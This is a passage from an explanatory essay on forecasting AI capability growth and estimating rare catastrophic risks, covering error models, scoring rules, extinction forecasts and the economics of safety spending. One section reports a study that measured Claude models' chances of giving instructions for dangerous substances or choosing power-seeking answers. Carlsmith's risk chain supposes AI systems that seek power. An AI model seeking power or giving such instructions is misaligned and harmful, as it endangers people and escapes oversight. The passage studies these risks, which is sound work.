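The table gives the square root of the bracket, which is the typical error as a multiple of one year's shock.

| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.8 |

When a forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back, the error in the drift is the larger of the two errors. Measuring more often within the same period doesn't reduce this error, because the average change depends only on the first and last values, though it does improve the estimate of K. When K is also estimated from a short record, the forecast errors follow Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than a normal distribution.

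To apply this to AI, suppose the yearly shock to time horizons, K, is half a doubling, which is a guess, and take the 1,024-hour forecast as the centre. With a three-year record and K known exactly, the 95% range after two years is about 300 to 3,500 hours. If K had to be estimated from only three yearly changes, the range would be about 70 to 15,600 hours. METR measures more often than once a year, so the right range is somewhere between the two. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies with faster progress had larger shocks, which suggests that half a doubling may be too low.

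Their data covered 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They dropped 13 without a clear record of falling costs, including nuclear power and crude oil. They tested forecasts for the other 53 by hindcasting. At each past date, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. This is a much harder test than checking how well a curve matches the data it was fitted to, and they cite several studies in which error ranges based on fit were too narrow.

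The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good years tended to follow good years, so the shocks canceled out more slowly than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between successive shocks, and the pooled errors then matched the predicted distribution. They found little evidence that the shocks themselves had fat tails.

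This is impressive for such a simple model, but two choices made the model look better. The paper set the strength of the correlation to match the same forecast errors, at a value well above the estimates from individual records. It also used the full records to decide which technologies had improved, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have known. Someone who extrapolated early gains in a technology that later stalled would have done worse.

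For solar panels, the method used prices up to 2013, when a watt of capacity cost 82 cents. The central forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, with a roughly 5% chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013. A plain trend line gives the central forecast but not that probability.

### Time or production?

Forecasters can use simple rules other than an exponential trend in time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses hindcasting to compare six rules on 62 technologies. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which began with a 1936 study of aeroplanes, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Goddard's law uses annual production instead. The other three are a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay and two combinations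 of the simpler rules.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse over short periods. A combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Adding parameters to an AI forecast to fit past data more closely could likewise make its predictions worse. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

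Wright's and Moore's laws did about equally well because production usually grew exponentially too. If cost halves every five years while cumulative production quadruples, extrapolating from time gives the same forecast as extrapolating from production. The forecasts differ only when production growth speeds up or slows down. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that steady growth in production also makes its effect on cost harder to estimate. AI forecasters have the same difficulty with computing power, which has grown so steadily that its effect is hard to separate from that of time. A forecast based on dates is therefore reliable only while computing power keeps growing at the same pace.

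### What past errors leave out

The biggest omission is a break in the trend. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors include some breaks, because several of their technologies changed pace and they kept those cases in the data. They judged these breaks too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts. But AI, unlike chemicals and televisions, could do the research that improves it, so the record of those technologies is a poor guide to how large a break in AI could be.

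Even a temporary change in the growth rate can have a lasting effect. *METR Time Horizons* describes a scenario in which time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, then go back to doubling every seven months. They would stay about ten times as long as they would have been without the two faster years.

The measure can also be wrong. According to *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that reanalyses METR's tasks, METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied with a similar model that gave horizons twice as long as METR's, so the correction is far from settled. It also affects dates less than its size suggests. In the post, it delays a one-month horizon by 20 months if growth is exponential and by 11 months if growth is faster than exponential.

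Task length may be a less meaningful measure for very long tasks. Cotra argues that few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a bug is hour-long, because people can split most big projects into pieces. If AI agents could split projects well, an AI that reliably managed 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. The 4,096-hour case would then be much less remote than it appears from the five and a half further doublings it requires. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

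Shocks can also affect every company at once. Suppose yearly shocks to each of ten AI companies have a standard deviation of one doubling. If the shocks are independent, the average across the companies has a standard deviation of 0.32 doublings. If half of the variance is shared, perhaps because all ten depend on the same chip factories, the standard deviation of the average is 0.74 doublings. Forecasters who treat companies or benchmarks as independent evidence therefore get ranges that are too narrow. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a comparison of expert and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred, so the errors for the six technologies were unlikely to be independent.

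### Mixing several models

One remedy is to give weights to several models instead of choosing one. The chance of exceeding some level L is then the weighted average of the chances under each model:

P(above L) = w₁ · P₁(above L) + w₂ · P₂(above L) + …

The weights w add up to 1. The table applies this to the 16-hour example, with invented weights and a standard deviation of one doubling around each forecast.

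| Doubling time | Weight | Chance of more than 2,048 hours | Chance of more than 16,384 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 50% | 0.02% | almost zero |
| 4 months | 40% | 16% | 0.003% |
| 3 months | 10% | 84% | 2.3% |
| All three | 100% | 15% | 0.23% |

The 4-month trend alone gives about the same chance of passing 2,048 hours as the mixture does. For 16,384 hours, its estimate is about one-seventieth of the mixture's 0.23%, almost all of which comes from the model with the smallest weight.

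Leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero, which is rarely what the forecaster believes. Far out in the tail, the forecast depends mostly on the choice of weights. For example, if we add a superexponential model with a weight of 5% and a 50% chance of passing 16,384 hours, and shrink the other weights to make room, the total probability of passing that mark rises from 0.23% to 2.7%.

In principle, a forecaster weights several growth models by judgement, then multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to later data. METR's data have not helped much with this, because *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four shapes of growth fitted them about equally well. The 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 years was June 2031 to October 2033 on its exponential curve, and July 2028 to March 2032 on a quadratic one, which speeds up. A curve with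 a ceiling almost never reached that horizon. The post also tested a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date, but the data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start.

If we give the exponential and quadratic curves half the weight each, the combined 95% interval runs from roughly autumn 2028 to summer 2033. Mixing their probabilities this way is better than averaging their central dates, because the average is spring 2031, which is too early for the exponential curve's interval and late for the quadratic curve's.

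METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That is a reason to put less weight on the hyperbola, but not to drop it, because the strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development came after that period. The weights have to depend mostly on factors outside the chart, such as how long computing power can keep growing, and reasonable people will choose different weights.

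### Checking the tails

Forecasters can check a stated probability with a scoring rule. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q, so honesty is the best strategy. Statisticians call such a rule "proper".

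The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of very unlikely events, though. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% scores 0.980 and one who gave it 0.01% scores 0.9998, even though the second probability was a hundred times lower. The logarithmic score, −ln p, gives them 4.6 and 9.2. It is also proper, and it penalizes misplaced certainty much more.

A proper score for ranges adds the width of the interval to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. For a 60% interval, the penalty is five times the distance of the miss. Cotra's January forecast had a 60% interval of 15 to 40 hours for the end of 2026, which is 1.4 doublings wide. If the year ends at 100 hours, the outcome is 1.3 doublings above the interval, and the score is 8.0. An interval of 10 to 120 hours would score 3.6. If the year ends at 24 hours, the narrow interval scores better, with 1.4 against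 3.6. It makes sense to measure growing quantities in doublings, since one large miss in hours would outweigh everything else.

It is simpler to count how often outcomes fall outside the stated intervals. With 80% intervals, about four outcomes in 20 should fall outside. If eight do, the intervals are probably too narrow, because intervals of the right width would have eight or more misses only about 3% of the time. Too few misses can mean the intervals are too wide. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports a forecast of transistor counts, based on data up to 2014, whose range contained every later value up to 2018. That is encouraging, but a range that was far too wide would also have contained them all.

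Counting misses works badly for the extremes. If someone's 99% intervals are really only 95% intervals, misses are five times as common as claimed, but there is still a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 independent forecasts. A hundred forecasts would almost certainly produce at least one miss, but few people have made that many independent forecasts about AI, and counting is impossible for events with no record.

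Even a single surprise is evidence against a forecaster's model if a rival model gave the event a higher probability. The strength of that evidence depends on how much higher the rival's probability was, because every forecaster sees some improbable things happen. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in a narrow model and 20% confident in a wider one, and an event occurs that had a 4% chance under the narrow model and a 20% chance under the wider one. The odds in favour of the narrow model fall from 4:1 to 4:5, so confidence in it drops from 80% to 44%. If the wider model had given the event only an 8% chance, confidence in the narrow model would have fallen only to 67%.

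*Quickly, There's No Time* recounts a surprise of this kind, a speed-up to which Daniel Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance. The surprise is a good reason to put more weight on models that made the speed-up more likely, but people notice surprises more than forecasts that came out as expected. If 25 independent events each have a 4% chance of happening, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will.

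Noisy measurements weaken the evidence further. Lee reports that after METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, METR researcher David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A high reading could be measurement error under either a narrow or a wide forecast, so it is weaker evidence about which forecast is right than an exact measurement would be.

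## Estimating the probability of rare and unprecedented events

Nobody can check a 1% chance of catastrophe by waiting to see how often catastrophes happen, so people estimate it from more common events, from the steps that would have to come first, or by judgement alone. All of these methods can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without anyone noticing.

### When something has never happened

The simplest estimate is a base rate, the share of past cases in which the event occurred. If it never occurred, the base rate is zero, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero. Suppose each trial has the same chance p of the event. The chance that n independent trials pass without it is (1 − p)^n, and we can look for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

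(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If surgeons have performed a new operation 300 times without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million operations without a death.

The limit is often too high to be reassuring. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, so the rule gives an upper limit of 3.7% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one use in the next 50 years would be about 85%. The record is also compatible with a risk close to zero.

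The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk, which is a bad assumption for AI. If companies had released 600 models without a catastrophe, the limit would be 0.5% per release, but it would apply only to a new model no more dangerous than the old ones. If only three earlier models were as capable as the new one, the exact formula would give a limit of 63%, which is too high to be useful. For human extinction, counting is misleading, because any record that people can read contains no human extinctions, however high the risk has been.

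### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting only the events themselves ignores the information in near misses. An engineer estimating the chance that a river will flood a town can use the highest water levels of past years, even if the town has never flooded. Extreme value theory, the statistics of such maximums, shows that under fairly general conditions the far end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. We can therefore fit one of these shapes to the largest observations and extend it beyond them, without knowing much about the ordinary ones.

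Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures of AI models. A developer might test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions, so a failure that never occurred in testing could still occur after release. For each test request, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a harmful answer instead of just recording whether one appeared. A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce, so they could often measure even tiny probabilities directly.

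They then fitted a straight line to the ten riskiest requests in the test, relating the logarithm of the number of requests to −log(−log p), where p is the probability of a harmful answer. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p for the riskiest request by a constant factor less than 1. The table shows an invented example in which that factor is 0.75. Its first two rows represent measurements and the others represent forecasts.

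| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest request | Chance that it produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |

Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's Claude models. In one experiment, they generated up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. The average error of those forecasts was 5 percentage points.

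Fitting only the tail of the scores underestimated the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. Over all sample sizes, 72% of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. In most of these cases, both the forecast and the actual probability were tiny, so the errors may not have mattered much in practice.

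The total risk can be high even when the risk from each request is tiny. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for at most a thousand times as many requests as they had sampled. They assumed that users would send the same kinds of requests as the testers, but people trying to misuse a model will change their requests when the first ones fail. The method also requires something that researchers can measure before a disaster happens. They can calculate the probability of a harmful answer in advance, but nobody knows how to measure how close the world has come to losing control of an AI system.

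### Multiplying the steps

When there are no near misses to measure, forecasters often split an event into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. The best-known example for AI is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Rose Hadshar gives his figures in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Carlsmith estimates the probability that each step happens by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

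| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% |
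| All four | about 14% |

Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%, so the remaining steps have a combined probability of a little over a third.

A chain like this is useful because a critic can say which step is wrong. But the product is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising all four probabilities by 10 percentage points gives 25%, and lowering them by 10 gives 6%. Few people could say whether their estimate for a step like these should be 40% or 50%.

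Multiplying can also give far too low an answer if the forecaster treats related steps as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out to be hard to control. Each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Taken separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying them gives 12.5%. The correct answer is about 36%, because if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the other two steps likely. Multiplying also leaves out any route to disaster that skips one of the steps. Forecasters can also overestimate the risk by telling a detailed story in which every step sounds likely, without looking for the step at which it would fail.

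### The chance that the argument is wrong

Whatever method produced an estimate, the method itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the estimate is very low. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and we think that even then the catastrophe would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total is

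10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. About 99.9% of it comes from the second term, so more precise calculations within the same argument would barely change the answer.

The risk if the argument is wrong is the hardest number to estimate. The next table varies only that risk and keeps the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

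| Risk of catastrophe if the argument is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Ord and colleagues concede that we usually have very little idea what this number should be. It can be small, though. If someone has miscalculated the odds of a lottery, any one ticket is still extremely unlikely to win. The correction matters most when the argument is the main reason to think the event is improbable.

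There is at least some evidence about how likely a flaw is. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff have strong reasons to be careful, yet they get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. Serious errors also happen in physics. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout irradiated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

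Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the RHIC collider opened in the United States, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a particle that would destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far above the risk they had calculated.

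The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth, the Moon and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival would look the same to us whether such collisions were harmless or we had been very lucky. The original report therefore hadn't shown that the collider was safe. The collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out the flaw. They corrected for it using the ages of planets and found an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

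*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists who assessed the larger collider, at CERN in Geneva, spoke of probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that physicists have misunderstood something relevant is vastly higher. CERN's written safety case was better than this number suggests, because it had three lines of argument. First, any black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should still have an electric charge, and natural black holes with a charge would have got stuck in the Earth long ago without destroying it. If both of these claims were wrong, the survival of certain dense stars would still rule out black holes that grow quickly. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million, but arguments that depend on the same physics could easily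 fail together.

If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk can be much higher but only very slightly lower. With a moderate estimate, the error could just as well go in either direction. The correction also applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument. They calculate that even if that argument had a 90% chance of being wrong, the estimate in their example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

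### What forecasters say about extinction

Most published probabilities of human extinction from AI come from judgement rather than a model. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which Hadshar summarises, participants estimated the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table shows their median answers.

| Deadline | 88 superforecasters | 29 AI experts | Ratio |
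|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The middle half of the experts' estimates for 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of superforecasters gave 1% or more, so the two groups overlap, and the experts' estimates differed from each other even more than the two groups' medians did. Some estimates from outside the tournament are even further apart. Scott Alexander gave 33% in *The extinction tournament*, and Hadshar lists an estimate of 0.0005% by 2120.

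*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with prizes for good explanations, hardly changed anyone's mind. Different expectations about AI progress explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median forecast for 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six.

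We can apply Ord and colleagues' formula to the superforecasters' one-in-a-million estimate of extinction risk for 2030. If there was a 1% chance that their whole picture of AI was wrong, their estimate implies that the risk of extinction in that case was below one in 10,000. That is a strong claim for a group that gave an average probability of under 10% to four AI results that later happened. But a careful forecaster has already allowed for being wrong, so it would be a mistake to raise every such estimate automatically.

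Nobody will know for decades which group was closer on extinction by 2100, so the tournament instead rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave a median of 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. These results are weaker evidence for low estimates than they appear, because superforecasters did better than experts mainly at predicting each other, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

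The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on several long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. So we can't defend superforecasters' low risk estimates by citing their record, or dismiss those estimates because superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

The median also depends on who takes part. According to the tournament's main report, published in 2023, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement, and people may join because they are worried or become worried after joining. In either case, the experts weren't a random sample of people who know about AI.

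The same report describes a survey that suggests the public's estimates of small risks depend heavily on how the question is asked. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample filled in the blank in "1 in X" after reading examples such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

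The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. People who think in percentages may rarely consider anything below 1%, while a list that includes a baby's chance of becoming president makes one in ten million seem like a normal answer. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute staff member expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, since they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the survey included neither group, and even an effect a thousand times weaker would change estimates by a factor of 600.

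Asking people about a very unlikely event may change how likely they think it is. According to the post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat a very small probability as zero but exaggerate it once someone makes them think about it.

A newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a less extreme outcome, in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports the answers from May and June 2026, gives a median expert probability by 2100 of 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Both are below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 for a catastrophe of the same size, without any assumption about progress. AI has advanced quickly since then, so experts probably haven't become less worried. The more likely reason for the lower figures is that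 the institute asked different people.

### Whether such numbers can guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. They accept that one can in principle give a probability to a unique event, and they do not object to companies or academics doing so. But they think that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that nobody can justify any particular figure. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

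Induction means estimating from similar past events, and its accuracy depends on how similar they are. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison. Political events are harder to estimate this way. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that forecasters could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

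Deduction means calculating the risk from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they know from thousands of small impacts how much rarer larger ones are, and can work out from physics how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technology and politics, and there is no such theory for these. Some forecasters use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but that doesn't tell us whether people could control such an AI.

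This leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found ordinary speculation, for example that AI might cool the planet to help computers run faster, or might look for resources in space and leave us alone. They argue that training in forecasting can't help much if there is little evidence to reason from.

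Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating very small risks, so a forecaster's good record doesn't show that their estimates of such risks can be trusted. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling from their scores which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

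Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about ordinary events, and luck on the ordinary questions hides the difference in skill. If both answered the same thousand questions about events with true chances between 0% and 1%, one would predict ten events and the other about five, which would usually be enough to tell them apart. By the rule of three, if 300 independent events were each forecast at 1% and none happened, that would already be evidence that the forecasts were too high. Forecasters could therefore test their skill on types of rare events with many cases, such as accidents or bank failures. But distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million would take tens of thousands of cases, and skill with bank failures might not carry over to AI. The essay is right about extinction but overstates the general point.

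Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates may be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for putting 0% on something that happens, which makes it safer to guess high. They mention in a footnote that there are also reasons why estimates may be too low, but leave them out because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. A reader objected in the essay's comments that if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can't also be confident that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk.

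Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and had earlier helped run the 2022 tournament, similarly argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that everyone who takes a position on AI policy has an implicit model of what will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" of the risk, and she asks which range they mean.

Her other argument is that words like "unlikely" mean different things to different people, while numbers can be compared and checked. Her own example supports this, because it contains errors that nobody could have found if she had written "very unlikely" and "a bit more likely" instead of numbers. In the example, someone thinks that the risk of extinction from AI is one in a million and that there is a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack. After such an attack, this person raises the extinction risk to one in a thousand.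 Hickman calls this a tenfold change, but it is a thousandfold one. It is also inconsistent with the starting figures, because a 1% chance of ending up at one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the risk today, ten times the stated total.

Hickman also reports that Metaculus forecasters collectively put the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Meanwhile, some newspapers were still predicting that it wouldn't happen. This example supports forecasting in general, but it is only one example, and an event with a 34% chance is far from a tail risk. Forecasters could also watch troop movements and draw comparisons with many earlier wars.

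The reply's strongest point is that leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgement. A government that decides against a safety rule because the risk is "speculative" has judged the risk too small to justify the cost. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against launching had no large trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. It also points out that because doing nothing is a choice too, rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management.

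Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing when a policy depends on one particular figure. If a rule is justified at a risk of 1% but not at 0.01%, no survey described here can settle whether to adopt it, because changing a question's wording shifted the public's answers by much more than that. Comparisons may be more reliable, since someone whose estimates are all ten times too high would still get the ratios between them right. In the 2026 survey, the median expert thought that rapid progress would make an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely as slow progress would.

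Evidence published since 2024 has weakened a claim on each side. Superforecasters and AI experts were about equally accurate on the tournament's resolved questions, although Narayanan and Kapoor thought superforecasters deserved more trust. People's record on AI progress has so far not shown whose views of the larger risks to believe, although Hickman hoped it would.

Smaller disasters could provide a better test, because a theory of how AI might cause a catastrophe usually has implications for smaller accidents too. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2035. Together, these imply a chance of about 31% by 2035. Forecasters can score predictions like this within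 a decade. Even a good score would leave the extremes uncertain, since *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) shows that forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still be badly wrong in the tail.

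## How much weight a small chance of catastrophe deserves

Homeowners insure against fires that have much less than a 1% chance of happening in any year, so a small probability can still be worth acting on. Whether a small risk of catastrophe justifies precautions depends on how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the precautions would help and what people would give up for them.

### The expected-value argument

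The usual argument for acting on a small risk has five premises:

1. The catastrophe has some probability.
2. It would be extremely costly.
3. Some action would lower the probability.
4. The action costs less than the expected loss it avoids, which is the drop in probability times the cost of the catastrophe.
5. We should choose the option with the best expected value.

If all five are true, we should take the action. We can put numbers on them using the value US government agencies place on preventing one death, about $10 million. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next ten years, and a safety programme would lower it to 0.9%. The programme is worth 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000 per person. Spread over the decade, that is $1,000 a year, a little over 1% of average US income. If the risk were one in a million and the programme again removed a tenth of it, it would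 be worth only $1 per person for the whole decade.

Critics reject different premises. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the first as a basis for government policy, because they think nobody can justify a particular probability. The economist William Nordhaus disputes an extreme version of the second, in which the expected loss is infinite, and points out that the third can also fail. People who worry about the downsides of delaying AI reject the fourth. Bradley Monton and other philosophers who would ignore tiny probabilities reject the fifth.

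The Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled how much to spend on AI safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). His main case assumes that AI poses a 1% risk of extinction within ten years and that safety spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, people who care only about their own lives should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

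All the inputs are uncertain, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. In a simplified version of the model, spending is worthwhile only if

E × T × W > 1

Here E is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is the value, in years of GDP, of the lives that the removable risk threatens. In the main case their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Because W is proportional to the risk, the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is below about a third of 1%.

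In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk by 2050 was 0.03% among superforecasters and 1.1% among AI experts. Under the model, the right amount to spend on safety is zero at the first estimate and 10% of GDP or more at the second. The zero shouldn't be taken literally, because the model treats all safety spending as equally good value at the start. A cheap measure that works well would be worth buying at a much lower risk.

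### Can the expected loss be infinite?

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes has no upper limit, however unlikely the worst outcomes are. His main example was climate change, but the mathematics is general.

The argument begins with the usual assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In the standard formula, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption and γ measures aversion to risk. If γ is 2, someone whose consumption halves values an extra dollar four times as much as before, and utility equals a constant minus 1/c, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

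The table shows two invented distributions of disasters, with γ set to 2 and today's consumption set to 1. Both give a 1% chance of a tenfold fall in consumption. Each further tenfold fall is 100 times less likely with the thinner tail, but only five times less likely with the fatter one.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Chance (thinner tail) | Expected loss | Chance (fatter tail) | Expected loss |
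|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.20 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.04% | 0.40 |
| 1/10,000 | 9,999 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 | 0.008% | 0.80 |

With the thinner tail, the expected losses add up to about 0.1. With the fatter tail, each row adds about twice as much as the row before, so the total grows without limit. This result depends as much on aversion to risk as on the tail. If γ were 1, the loss would grow only with the logarithm of the fall, and both totals would be finite.

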